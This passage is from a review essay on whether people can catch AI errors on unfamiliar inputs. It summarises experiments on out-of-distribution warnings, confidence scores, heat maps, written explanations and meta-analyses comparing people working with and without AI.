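A graded score can give more information than a yes-or-no warning. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park and colleagues (2021) turned the output of software that detects OOD inputs into a score for users of health applications. They called it a "confidence score", although it reflects how closely an input resembles the training data. The detectors they tested separated in-distribution from OOD datasets with high accuracy for images, sound and motion data.

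In an online study of distribution shift, people making a medical decision trusted results with a high score and disregarded results with a low one. This shows that people can understand and use such a score. But trust and willingness to act don't measure accuracy, or how much better people do with AI than alone. Disregarding a result improves a decision only if the person has a better basis for making it, which someone asking an app about a mole may not have.

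A high score doesn't mean the prediction is right, either. The ICPSR model was wrong on almost a third of the defendants who resembled its training data.

### Showing the model's own confidence

An ordinary confidence score is a model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. It is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of answers scored 80% are right. Calibration holds for a particular population, so a distribution shift can destroy it. The Chicago arrest models lost their calibration when Montana and colleagues applied them to a younger cohort. A model can even be more confident on inputs far from its training data, because extending a linear trend beyond that data can push the predicted probability towards 0 or 1.

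Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to AI advice when its stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering a puzzle alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%. They counted advice as calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

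Advice with calibrated confidence raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first answers, while advice with miscalibrated confidence raised it by 2 points, which was within the margin of error. The confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven others, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

The confidence labels changed how people treated both right and wrong advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured how strongly people abandoned right first answers for wrong advice, relative to keeping them. This index was 0.14 when the wrong advice had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. A similar index for rejecting right advice was 5.96 at low confidence and 0.53 at high confidence. A low score can therefore protect people from wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject right advice. A novelty warning carries the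 same risk when the model is right about an unusual input.

The AI was a script with no training data, so none of the puzzles was out-of-distribution in any meaningful sense. Participants' first answers served as the unaided baseline, which shows how their answers changed but not how a separate group would have done without AI.

Calibrated scores may not be the most useful ones to show. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to make people's final answers as accurate as possible. Fregosi and colleagues object to such adjustments because of concerns about transparency and over-reliance. Distribution shift is also a problem, because an adjustment that makes people follow confident answers more readily will do harm on any new population where the model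 is confidently wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average across the wider literature, displaying confidence had no significant effect on how well people performed with AI. Their average mixes good and bad confidence scores, and models that were better and worse at the task than the people using them, so displaying confidence could still help in some settings. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will catch the model's errors once a confidence score is added.

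### Can people learn to reinterpret a misleading score?

With enough feedback, people can often notice when an input is unlike the training data. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

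After 50 rounds, people had learned to correct for both overconfidence and underconfidence in the AI. With the overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They had more trouble when the confidence scores were reversed, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. In that condition, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

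Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If the AI reports confidence c, the person believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69, so people treated a reported confidence of 50% as roughly 65% and one of 90% as roughly 89%. After each round, b changes by a learning rate times the prediction error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. w changes by a learning rate times the same error times log(c / (1 − c)).

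Suppose the AI starts making errors while reporting 90% confidence, as a model might on a new population, and take an illustrative learning rate of 0.1. After one error, the person's belief that the AI is right when it reports 90% confidence falls from 89% to 83%. It falls below 50% only after five errors in a row. By then w is slightly negative, so the person would also disregard high confidence on familiar inputs, where the score still works, unless they had learned to treat the two kinds of input separately.

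In practice, the feedback may also come too late. A pretrial officer finds out months later whether a released defendant came to court. Li and Steyvers did not test a shift in inputs, and they could not have measured an unaided baseline with their task, because people working alone would have had no correct answer to find.

### Practice, disclosure and lessons on where the model fails

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) describes an experiment in teaching people to look for a model's faults, partly because a model's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on OOD data. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with the model's answer and highlighted words. After ten reviews, 177 people practised "debugging", in which they corrected misleading highlights on eight more reviews, decided whether the model's answer was right, and got feedback.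 A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten.

Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the model's advice was right, they accepted the advice less often (38% of the time before the exercise, 30% after). They were also no better at keeping a right first answer when the advice was wrong (64% before, 61% after). The researchers suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The exercise could easily have done this, because the model was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the test reviews. Even before the exercise, participants thought the model was right on about six reviews out of ten, when it was right on eight.

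Accuracy may have fallen for other reasons, since the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. The model was wrong on only two reviews in each set of ten, too few to measure precisely how well people resist bad advice. Despite the study's motivation, the test reviews came from the model's own dataset, so they were in-distribution. Everyone gave a first answer alone, but no group worked without AI throughout.

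Telling people how good the model is can work better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to distinguish lies from truth. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its quality, they did worse than they could have done on their own, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their accuracy recovered when the experimenters revealed how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew its quality.

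This experiment could detect the harm because it compared people's performance with their own unaided ability. It did not involve OOD inputs, but the situation resembles one where a model's advice has become poor without its users knowing. Disclosure brought people back to their unaided level, which is the best a warning can do if it works by making them ignore the AI. To give a similar warning about a distribution shift, someone would first have to measure the model's accuracy on the new kind of input.

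More specific lessons can tell people when to rely on the model, when to ignore it and when to work through the problem with it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes learning rules for this from data and teaching them to users before they start work. The method needs examples paired with human predictions, because whether people should ignore the model depends on their own accuracy as well as the model's. The rules cover only the kinds of cases found in the examples, so if the examples include no teenagers, the lesson can't describe how well the model does on them. General teaching about machine learning, which Chiang and Yin (2022) studied in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, could at least make people aware that such gaps exist.

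### How a warning can fail

Warning software may miss cases that differ from the training data. If it only checks whether each feature is within the training range, it would not flag a 26-year-old with 30 prior arrests, even if nobody in the training data had that combination. And no check on inputs alone can detect a change like the one in Chicago, where the risk of arrest fell for people with the same record.

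Failing to flag an out-of-distribution input does more harm if people take the absence of a warning as approval. In the worked example, people who disagree with the model normally switch to its answer 60% of the time. Suppose a warning cuts that rate to 20%, and 10% of in-distribution inputs trigger a false warning. The last column below assumes that people switch 80% of the time when they see no warning. Each figure is the accuracy of assisted people.

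| Inputs | No warning system | Warnings, silence has no effect | Warnings, silence taken as approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 79.0% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| OOD, detector catches 70% | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| OOD, detector catches 20% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.2% |

If people treat the absence of a warning as approval, a detector that catches fewer than a third of OOD inputs makes them less accurate on OOD inputs than they would be with no warnings. This might not show in an overall score, because the same habit makes people more accurate on in-distribution inputs.

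In DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' study, adding endorsements to warnings increased the reduction in deviation from 35% to 49%. If every outlier triggers a warning, the absence of a warning already means that an input is typical, and an endorsement adds no information. Since endorsements helped anyway, participants probably hadn't fully drawn that conclusion when they saw no warning. Explicit endorsements therefore help when the detector is right, but they also wrongly mark as typical every unusual input that it misses.

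A message that an input looks typical may also make people work less hard. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The experiment did not test messages about whether an input is typical, but they could plausibly have the same effect.

False alarms create a different problem when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches 70% of them, with the same 10% false alarm rate. It will flag 35 OOD inputs and 95 ordinary ones. The model will be right on about 78% of the flagged inputs, compared with 70% for people working alone. Someone who tracked these results could reasonably decide to ignore the warnings, but would then also ignore the 35 that were correct.

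Even if a detector correctly flags every input that is unfamiliar to the model, people may still do worse than the model on those inputs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model was about eight percentage points more accurate than unaided people on the short biographies. If people normally switched to the model's answer in half of the cases where they disagreed with it, a warning that cut that to a quarter would have lowered their accuracy by about two points.

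## Do explanations help people recognise the model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs?

Warning people about unusual inputs requires separate software to detect them. Many systems already show an explanation with each answer, so it would be convenient if people could tell from the explanation when the model is unreliable. There is a simple reason to doubt that they can do so with the most common kind of explanation, which highlights the features that mattered to the model's answer.

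### Why the 19-year-old's explanation looks normal

Suppose a linear model's training data cover only defendants aged 25 or over, with an average age of 37. Its risk score is the logarithm of the odds of rearrest, and each extra year of age lowers the score by 0.05. Age therefore adds 0.55 to a 26-year-old's score and 0.90 to a 19-year-old's, compared with a defendant of average age. For both, the display colours age as a feature that raises the risk, perhaps slightly more strongly for the 19-year-old. The colour doesn't show that the training data include many 26-year-olds but no 19-year-olds.

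If risk stops rising as age falls below 25, the right figure for the 19-year-old is 0.60. The model then overstates the risk, by about seven percentage points if the true risk is 50%. The explanation still accurately describes the model's calculation, and a user who sees that youth raised the predicted risk will probably find that reasonable.

Adding a margin of error to the display might not help either. In an ordinary linear regression on one feature, the standard error of the fitted line at x is

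σ × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n × s²))

where n is the number of training records, x̄ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and σ is the typical size of the model's errors. With 10,000 records and a standard deviation of nine years, this is 0.010σ at age 37 and 0.022σ at age 19. The uncertainty more than doubles but remains tiny, because the formula assumes that the same straight line continues below 25.

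Neural networks are more complicated, but their explanations can look just as ordinary on unfamiliar inputs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave several networks pictures of clothing and made heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to each network. One network had been trained to classify clothing, and another had been trained only on handwritten digits. For one common type of heat map, these two networks' maps scored 0.70 on an index of visual similarity where identical images score 1. The networks' rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated, but a person looking at the maps would have had trouble telling which network had not been trained on clothing.

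Other kinds of explanation could reveal more. The training records most similar to the 19-year-old's would be of people aged 25 and 26, and an attentive user who saw them might notice that none was a teenager. An explanation can also make an answer easy to check. If a program marks a route through a maze, the user can see whether it runs into a wall without knowing anything about the program's training data.

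### A model that adds $350,000 per bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the linear-model problem directly. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. One group worked unaided. The other four saw predictions from a linear model with either two or eight features, either alone or with the model's weights as an explanation.

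The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, regardless of the number of bedrooms. That worked well enough for typical apartments. But it priced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet $638,000 higher than a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet.

On typical apartments, people with the model were more accurate than people without it, though less accurate than the model alone. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the model corrected some of its error but were still less accurate than people who had never seen a prediction. Without the unaided group, this result would have looked like successful oversight, as in the worked example from earlier sections.

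On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights made larger errors than people who saw only its prediction. They also stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, although that apartment had no true price to compare against. A second experiment with 750 people, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, had similar results.

The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people with numbers, so that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Anchoring was another possible explanation, because people in these experiments had guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the weights may have guessed a bad prediction accurately and then anchored on it. Two further experiments support the overload explanation. When people priced all the apartments before hearing about the model, those who later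 saw the weights corrected its errors as well as those who did not. In the last experiment, with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and people who saw the weights still did worse. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the weights were no longer at a disadvantage.

So the people who saw the weights had all the information they needed, including the price of an extra bathroom, but many did not connect it to the apartment they were shown. The last experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show whether people who got the message did better than they would have without the model.

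The two-bathroom apartment came from the same sales records as the training data, so it is rare but not strictly OOD. The researchers invented the other apartment because the records contained nothing suitable, which makes it closer to OOD. They chose both because the model would price them far too high. Hundreds of people's reactions to these two apartments are good evidence that showing the model's weights can make a large error harder to notice, but they provide little evidence about unusual apartments that the model prices correctly.

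### Unknown dog breeds and hidden clues

Adebayo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with inputs that were OOD by any definition. They asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognised ten dog breeds. Participants saw dog photographs with the model's labels and one of three types of heat map, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale. In one condition, all the dogs belonged to breeds missing from the training data.

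Participants did not recommend the model in that condition, mostly because they could see that the labels were wrong. Every label was wrong, as with the fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, and anyone who knew the breeds could tell. The type of heat map made no significant difference. Participants recognised the model's failure on OOD inputs without needing an explanation.

The experiment had no prediction-only or unaided group, so the evidence that heat maps contributed little comes from participants' stated reasons. Participants also judged the model as a whole, rather than its individual predictions. A person can decide that a model is not ready for sale after seeing a few absurd labels and still miss an individual error later.

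In another condition, every dog of a given breed appeared against the same background in the training photographs, which gave the model a shortcut. The heat maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the highlights were not where they expected. They still rejected this model less firmly than the other faulty ones, presumably because its labels looked right. Such a shortcut matters for distribution shift because the model will fail when the background changes, for example when a beagle, always shown in a canyon during training, appears somewhere else.

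A follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined whether people can find a shortcut that they don't already suspect. The study had 200 participants in two groups, and the researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median rating of the model that relied on a shortcut, where 5 means participants would "definitely" recommend it.

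| Display | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But a 3 is only a neutral score, and seeing influential training examples also lowered the rating of a sound model from 4 to 3 among people who had not been told about shortcuts. People rejected the faulty model only when they knew what to look for and used a method that tests the importance of concepts named in advance.

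These photographs were not OOD, and the task was to judge the model before it failed, which would be the best time to discover a shortcut. But someone who already suspects that a model depends on the background can also test it with new backgrounds, without an explanation.

### When the explanation itself looks wrong

Even if an explanation for an unfamiliar input did look odd, unlike the 19-year-old's, people would still have to notice this and trust the answer less. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether people do. The study asked 1,058 participants to guess ages from photographs of faces and showed some of them deliberately faulty heat maps. Every assisted group below saw the same model predictions, and only the heat maps differed.

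| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction with the model's real heat map | 8.0 |
| Prediction with a map from a faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction with a random map that avoids the face | 8.7 |

Seeing the prediction reduced people's error by about a year and a half. None of the maps changed accuracy significantly compared with the prediction alone, and the faulty ones did not make people follow the model significantly less closely. The experiment had a good chance of detecting differences of a year but not of a few months, so the real map may have helped slightly.

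Participants found even the random maps fairly reasonable, rating them 4.7 out of 7 compared with 5.4 for the real ones. One noticed that the highlights missed the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Following a good prediction despite a bad explanation was sensible, because the predictions came from a sound model. But the faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust even when the prediction was inaccurate. Seeing predictions also made people worse on photographs where the model did badly and they would have done well alone.

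The photographs came from the model's own dataset. The researchers sampled them evenly across ages, so the sample included more old people than usual, which raised the model's error from 5.2 years to 8.5. This changed the mix of ages but did not introduce kinds of faces that were new to the model.

Trained professionals also followed a model whose explanations should have made them suspicious. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital clinicians in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. Each also judged two cases without AI, so the unaided baseline came from the same people on different cases.

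Accuracy rose by 4.4 points over the baseline when people had a standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they had predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the loss, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). Some of those explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study.

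Nothing indicates that the patients were OOD, but the researchers built models that were systematically wrong, and a real shift can make a model systematically wrong for one group of patients. Unlike in the example of the 19-year-old, the explanations contained a clue to the problem, yet clinicians with the medical knowledge to understand it were still misled.

### Similar cases can make a wrong answer more convincing

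Showing people similar training cases could help them spot a model's mistakes. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, describe a classifier that labelled an ibex "parachute" because the closest training pictures also showed clouds in a blue sky. A person who sees the ibex, a wild goat, next to five pictures of parachutes can easily reject that label.

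The model's mistakes are harder to recognise in pictures of birds. A classifier usually mistakes one species for another because they look alike, so the training pictures that misled it will look alike to a layperson too. The researchers asked people whether the model had labelled pictures of birds correctly, when half the labels were wrong. They tested several displays, each with about 60 people. Some people saw only the label and a confidence score. Others also saw five similar training pictures, and others saw training pictures with boxes linking matching regions, such as the wings in two pictures.

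The last two columns of the table below use the experiment's acceptance rates to estimate how many labels people would judge correctly if the model were right 85% or 60% of the time.

| Display | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Judged correctly, model 85% right | Judged correctly, model 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 59% | 83% | 70% |
| Similar pictures | 96% | 67% | 87% | 71% |
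| Similar pictures with matching regions | 86% | 47% | 81% | 73% |

Seeing similar pictures alone made people accept more labels, both correct and incorrect. Seeing boxes around matching regions made people reject more of both, but the effect was much larger for incorrect labels, so people became better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones. The boxes seem to matter, because people who saw the same pictures without them did about as well as people with no explanation.

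The best display depends on how often the model is wrong. If people kept accepting right and wrong labels at these rates, matching regions would be the worst of the three displays for a model that is right 85% of the time and the best for one that is right 60%. A developer who compared the displays only on familiar inputs could easily choose the wrong one for unfamiliar inputs.

The people in this experiment saw only ordinary test pictures. The paper's "out-of-distribution" results are for the classifiers alone, which were slightly more accurate on sketches and doctored photographs when they compared matching regions. Each group saw a different classifier's answers, so some of the differences between groups may come from the pictures. This is a particular problem in the second task, where people judged labels for everyday objects and those given no explanation did best.

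The experiment also had no unaided group. Nguyen and colleagues report a "human-only" accuracy, but they measured it in people who saw the model's label and, in most groups, its explanation. Their claim that people and AI together are more accurate than "human-alone" is therefore based on comparing two ways of using the AI.

### Fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The most detailed recent test of plain-English explanations written by large language models is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in a later version in August 2026. In the first of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right on ten of them.

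One of the four displays gave only the model's prediction and confidence. Each of the other three added either a heat map, similar pictures or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the written explanations to support the diagnosis of a separate image classifier, so they were arguments for that diagnosis rather than a record of how the classifier had reached it.

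Overall, AI assistance raised people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much their accuracy changed when the model was right and when it was wrong. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the model accuracy below which assistance would make people less accurate, assuming they kept responding to the model's right and wrong answers in the same way.

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
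|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

Written explanations had the largest effect, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they increased the gain from right answers by about 56% and the loss from wrong ones by about 45%, so the break-even point hardly moved. If the explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad, the break-even point would have fallen substantially, because people would have kept most of the gain and avoided much of the loss.

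The model was right 83% of the time, so being persuaded by it improved people's performance overall. If people responded the same way on an unfamiliar population where the model was right only half the time, they would lose 3.0 points with the prediction alone and 3.9 with a written explanation. The experiment did not include such a population, and the model's errors were ordinary ones. Each person saw only two of these errors, so the differences between displays are less certain than the overall effect.

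One wrong explanation shows why laypeople found the text hard to resist. The classifier had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can see that this is true of the picture but may not know that it doesn't settle the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise made them resistant to bad advice. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

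The physicians may have seemed resistant because they had very few right answers to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Suppose that laypeople were right about 70% of the time on the photographs that the model got wrong. A fall of 21.1 points would then mean they gave up about 30% of their right answers. If physicians had given up the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points, which would be hard to detect when each physician saw two or three wrong predictions from the model.

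Because the two tasks differed in difficulty, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. But people can fit that description without deferring to the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time unaided has a 78% chance of missing two cases that the AI also gets wrong. Students who know less dermatology will miss both even more often, so this comparison doesn't show whether expertise protects people from bad advice.

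The explanations didn't clearly help the experts either. Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant. But with the written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the model was wrong. This could be useful in a clinic that asks for a second opinion whenever a physician is unsure.

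The effect also depended on when physicians saw the AI's answer. When they saw it before forming their own, written explanations produced the largest increase in the share who were deferential, 19 points. This fits the apartment experiments, where seeing the weights did no harm to people who had already settled on their own prices.

The researchers also found that the photographs on which people most clearly outperformed the AI often had atypical symptoms or unexpected features. This is encouraging for oversight of unusual cases. But they chose these photographs because people had done well on them, so the pattern needs testing on unusual cases chosen in advance.

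### Explanations help when they make checking cheap

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a task where people could check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation that made the answer easy to check. The benefit depended on how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to use. The researchers argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort rather than following AI automatically.

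This decision can be written as an inequality. A person should check an answer if

p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that they think the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would lead them to correct an error, V is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose someone thinks a right answer is worth 100 seconds of effort, expects the AI to be wrong 10% of the time, and would correct 90% of its errors by checking. Checking is then worth nine seconds. They will skip a check that takes 30 seconds, but will make one that takes five.

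Now suppose the inputs change and the AI is wrong 40% of the time. Checking is worth 36 seconds, so even the 30-second check is worth making. But a person who hasn't noticed the change still thinks checking is worth nine seconds, and skips the 30-second check. The five-second check is worth making whether or not they notice the change. A quick check can therefore catch errors on OOD inputs even when people don't recognise that the inputs are unfamiliar, which they often don't.

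Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. This accounts for much of the evidence above. A heat map of a face doesn't help anyone verify an age, and a layperson can't use a written description of a mole to verify a diagnosis. Matching regions at least give people something specific to compare.

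An explanation can still help people check the model's answer on OOD inputs if the check relies on the input itself, because a distribution shift need not weaken that kind of check. A check that relies on the training data may fail along with the model.

| Task | What a person could check | Effect of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way out of a maze | Whether the marked route crosses a wall | The check still works |
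| Identifying a bird | Whether its features match those in labelled pictures | An unknown species has no correctly labelled pictures to match |
| Pricing an apartment | What similar apartments sold for | There may be no similar sales |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | Nothing until months later | There was no check to begin with |

Even a perfect check only shows that the AI is wrong. The person must then find the right answer, and their chance of doing so depends on their unaided ability. Suppose the OOD accuracies from the worked example applied to an unfamiliar kind of maze: people solve 70% alone, the AI solves 60%, and their errors are independent. If people rejected 90% of the AI's wrong routes and 5% of its right ones, then solved the rejected mazes themselves, they would get about 84% right. Rejecting just 39% of the wrong routes would be enough to beat their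 unaided 70%.

That is far better than the 64% that assisted people score in the worked example. But the maze experiments used a simulated AI with no training data, so they did not test unfamiliar mazes. On an unfamiliar maze, a real model might mark routes so confusing that checking them would take as long as solving the maze.

Whether checking is possible also depends on the user's expertise. An experienced birdwatcher might see from the matching regions that the beak is wrong for the species, while a beginner might notice only that both birds are brown. Experiments that recruit crowdworkers may therefore underestimate how much explanations could help specialists, although the hospital experiment is a reason not to assume that specialists will use them.

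## How often does AI assistance leave people better off than working alone?

Few experiments have tested people on OOD inputs, but hundreds have compared people working with AI and people working alone on ordinary tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results in two meta-analyses. Their 2024 review covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older predictive models. Their October 2026 update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents did its searching, reading and data extraction.

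| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes (individual results) | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes that include AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI vs people alone | g = +0.64 | g = +0.53 |
| People with AI vs the better of people alone and AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, yet both found that AI usually helps people and that a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The update has much less evidence for the second finding, because fewer than 9% of its effect sizes include a score for the AI alone. Experiments that measure the AI alone may also differ from the rest in other ways.

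### What half a standard deviation means

Experiments measure performance in different units, so the meta-analyses convert every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The last factor corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate the difference. With 20 people per group, it lowers the result by 2%. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

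The same gain in accuracy can produce different values of g. In the worked example from earlier sections, the model raises people's accuracy on in-distribution items from 70% to 79%. If people's underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of six points, this gain gives a g of about 0.8 when each person judges 20 items and about 1.2 when each judges 100. The longer test gives a larger g because luck adds less to the spread of scores. The experiments in the 2024 review ranged from 15 images to 500.

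The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often assistance hurts, which the average alone doesn't show. The average of 0.53 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61 and comes from 451 experiments, which implies that individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.86. According to the update, about 93% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, then assistance made people worse in about a quarter of the experiments. The same calculation for the 2024 review gives about a tenth. This calculation also suggests that people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone in slightly more than a quarter of the 54 recent experiments that measured all three. "Worse" can mean slower or less creative, since the update combines speed and quality with accuracy.

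The benefit over people alone may be somewhat inflated. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard method for estimating missing studies found none. Removing outliers lowers the benefit from 0.53 to 0.45 and shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. Using AI agents adds another source of error. In small checks, a second AI system from a different developer agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

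### Who is stronger alone matters most

In the 2026 update, the best predictor of whether AI helped people was whether the AI or the person did better alone. People with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. The formula T − H = s(A − H) predicts this pattern for people who switch to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong.

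The 2024 review was more encouraging, as it found that people gained from AI assistance even when they were stronger than the AI. The benefit was 0.46 in those cases and 0.74 when the AI was stronger. To gain from a weaker AI, many participants must have been choosing when to follow it. It is unclear why the update did not find the same gain. Fluent text may make generative AI's mistakes harder to spot, but the tasks and participants also changed, and the evidence comes from only 54 recent experiments.

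Part of the pattern could also be a statistical artefact, because the same unaided score is used to decide whether people or the AI are stronger and as the baseline for measuring the benefit. Suppose people and the AI are equally accurate, the AI's score is exact, and the unaided group's score has a standard error of two points. If the group scores above its true accuracy by chance, people count as stronger and the measured benefit is on average 1.6 points too low. If it scores below, the AI counts as stronger and the measured benefit is on average 1.6 points too high, so noise alone creates a 3.2-point difference between the two kinds of experiment. This problem disappears when one side is far ahead, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

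The pattern matters for OOD inputs because a model that is more accurate than people on familiar inputs may be less accurate than them on unfamiliar ones. If the update's results carried over, a large benefit from assistance would then disappear or become a loss. But the meta-analyses compare different tasks, people and systems, whereas a distribution shift changes only the inputs. People who use a weak AI from the start may learn to distrust it, while people whose AI has been reliable have good reason to keep trusting it when an unfamiliar input appears. The harm under a shift could therefore be greater than these averages suggest.

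Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for OOD inputs. The update also excludes simple predictive models, which rules out experiments with linear models, such as those by Liu and colleagues.

The update found larger benefits when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is mildly encouraging for systems that send unusual cases to people and ordinary ones to the model. However, the 2024 review found only three experiments that set such a division in advance, and their average advantage over people or the AI alone, whichever did better, was not statistically significant.

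### Why studies with explanations report larger benefits

The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI in studies where it gave an explanation, while the 2024 review found no significant difference. The update's result seems to conflict with the experiments in the previous section, where explanations often did little to help people recognise errors.

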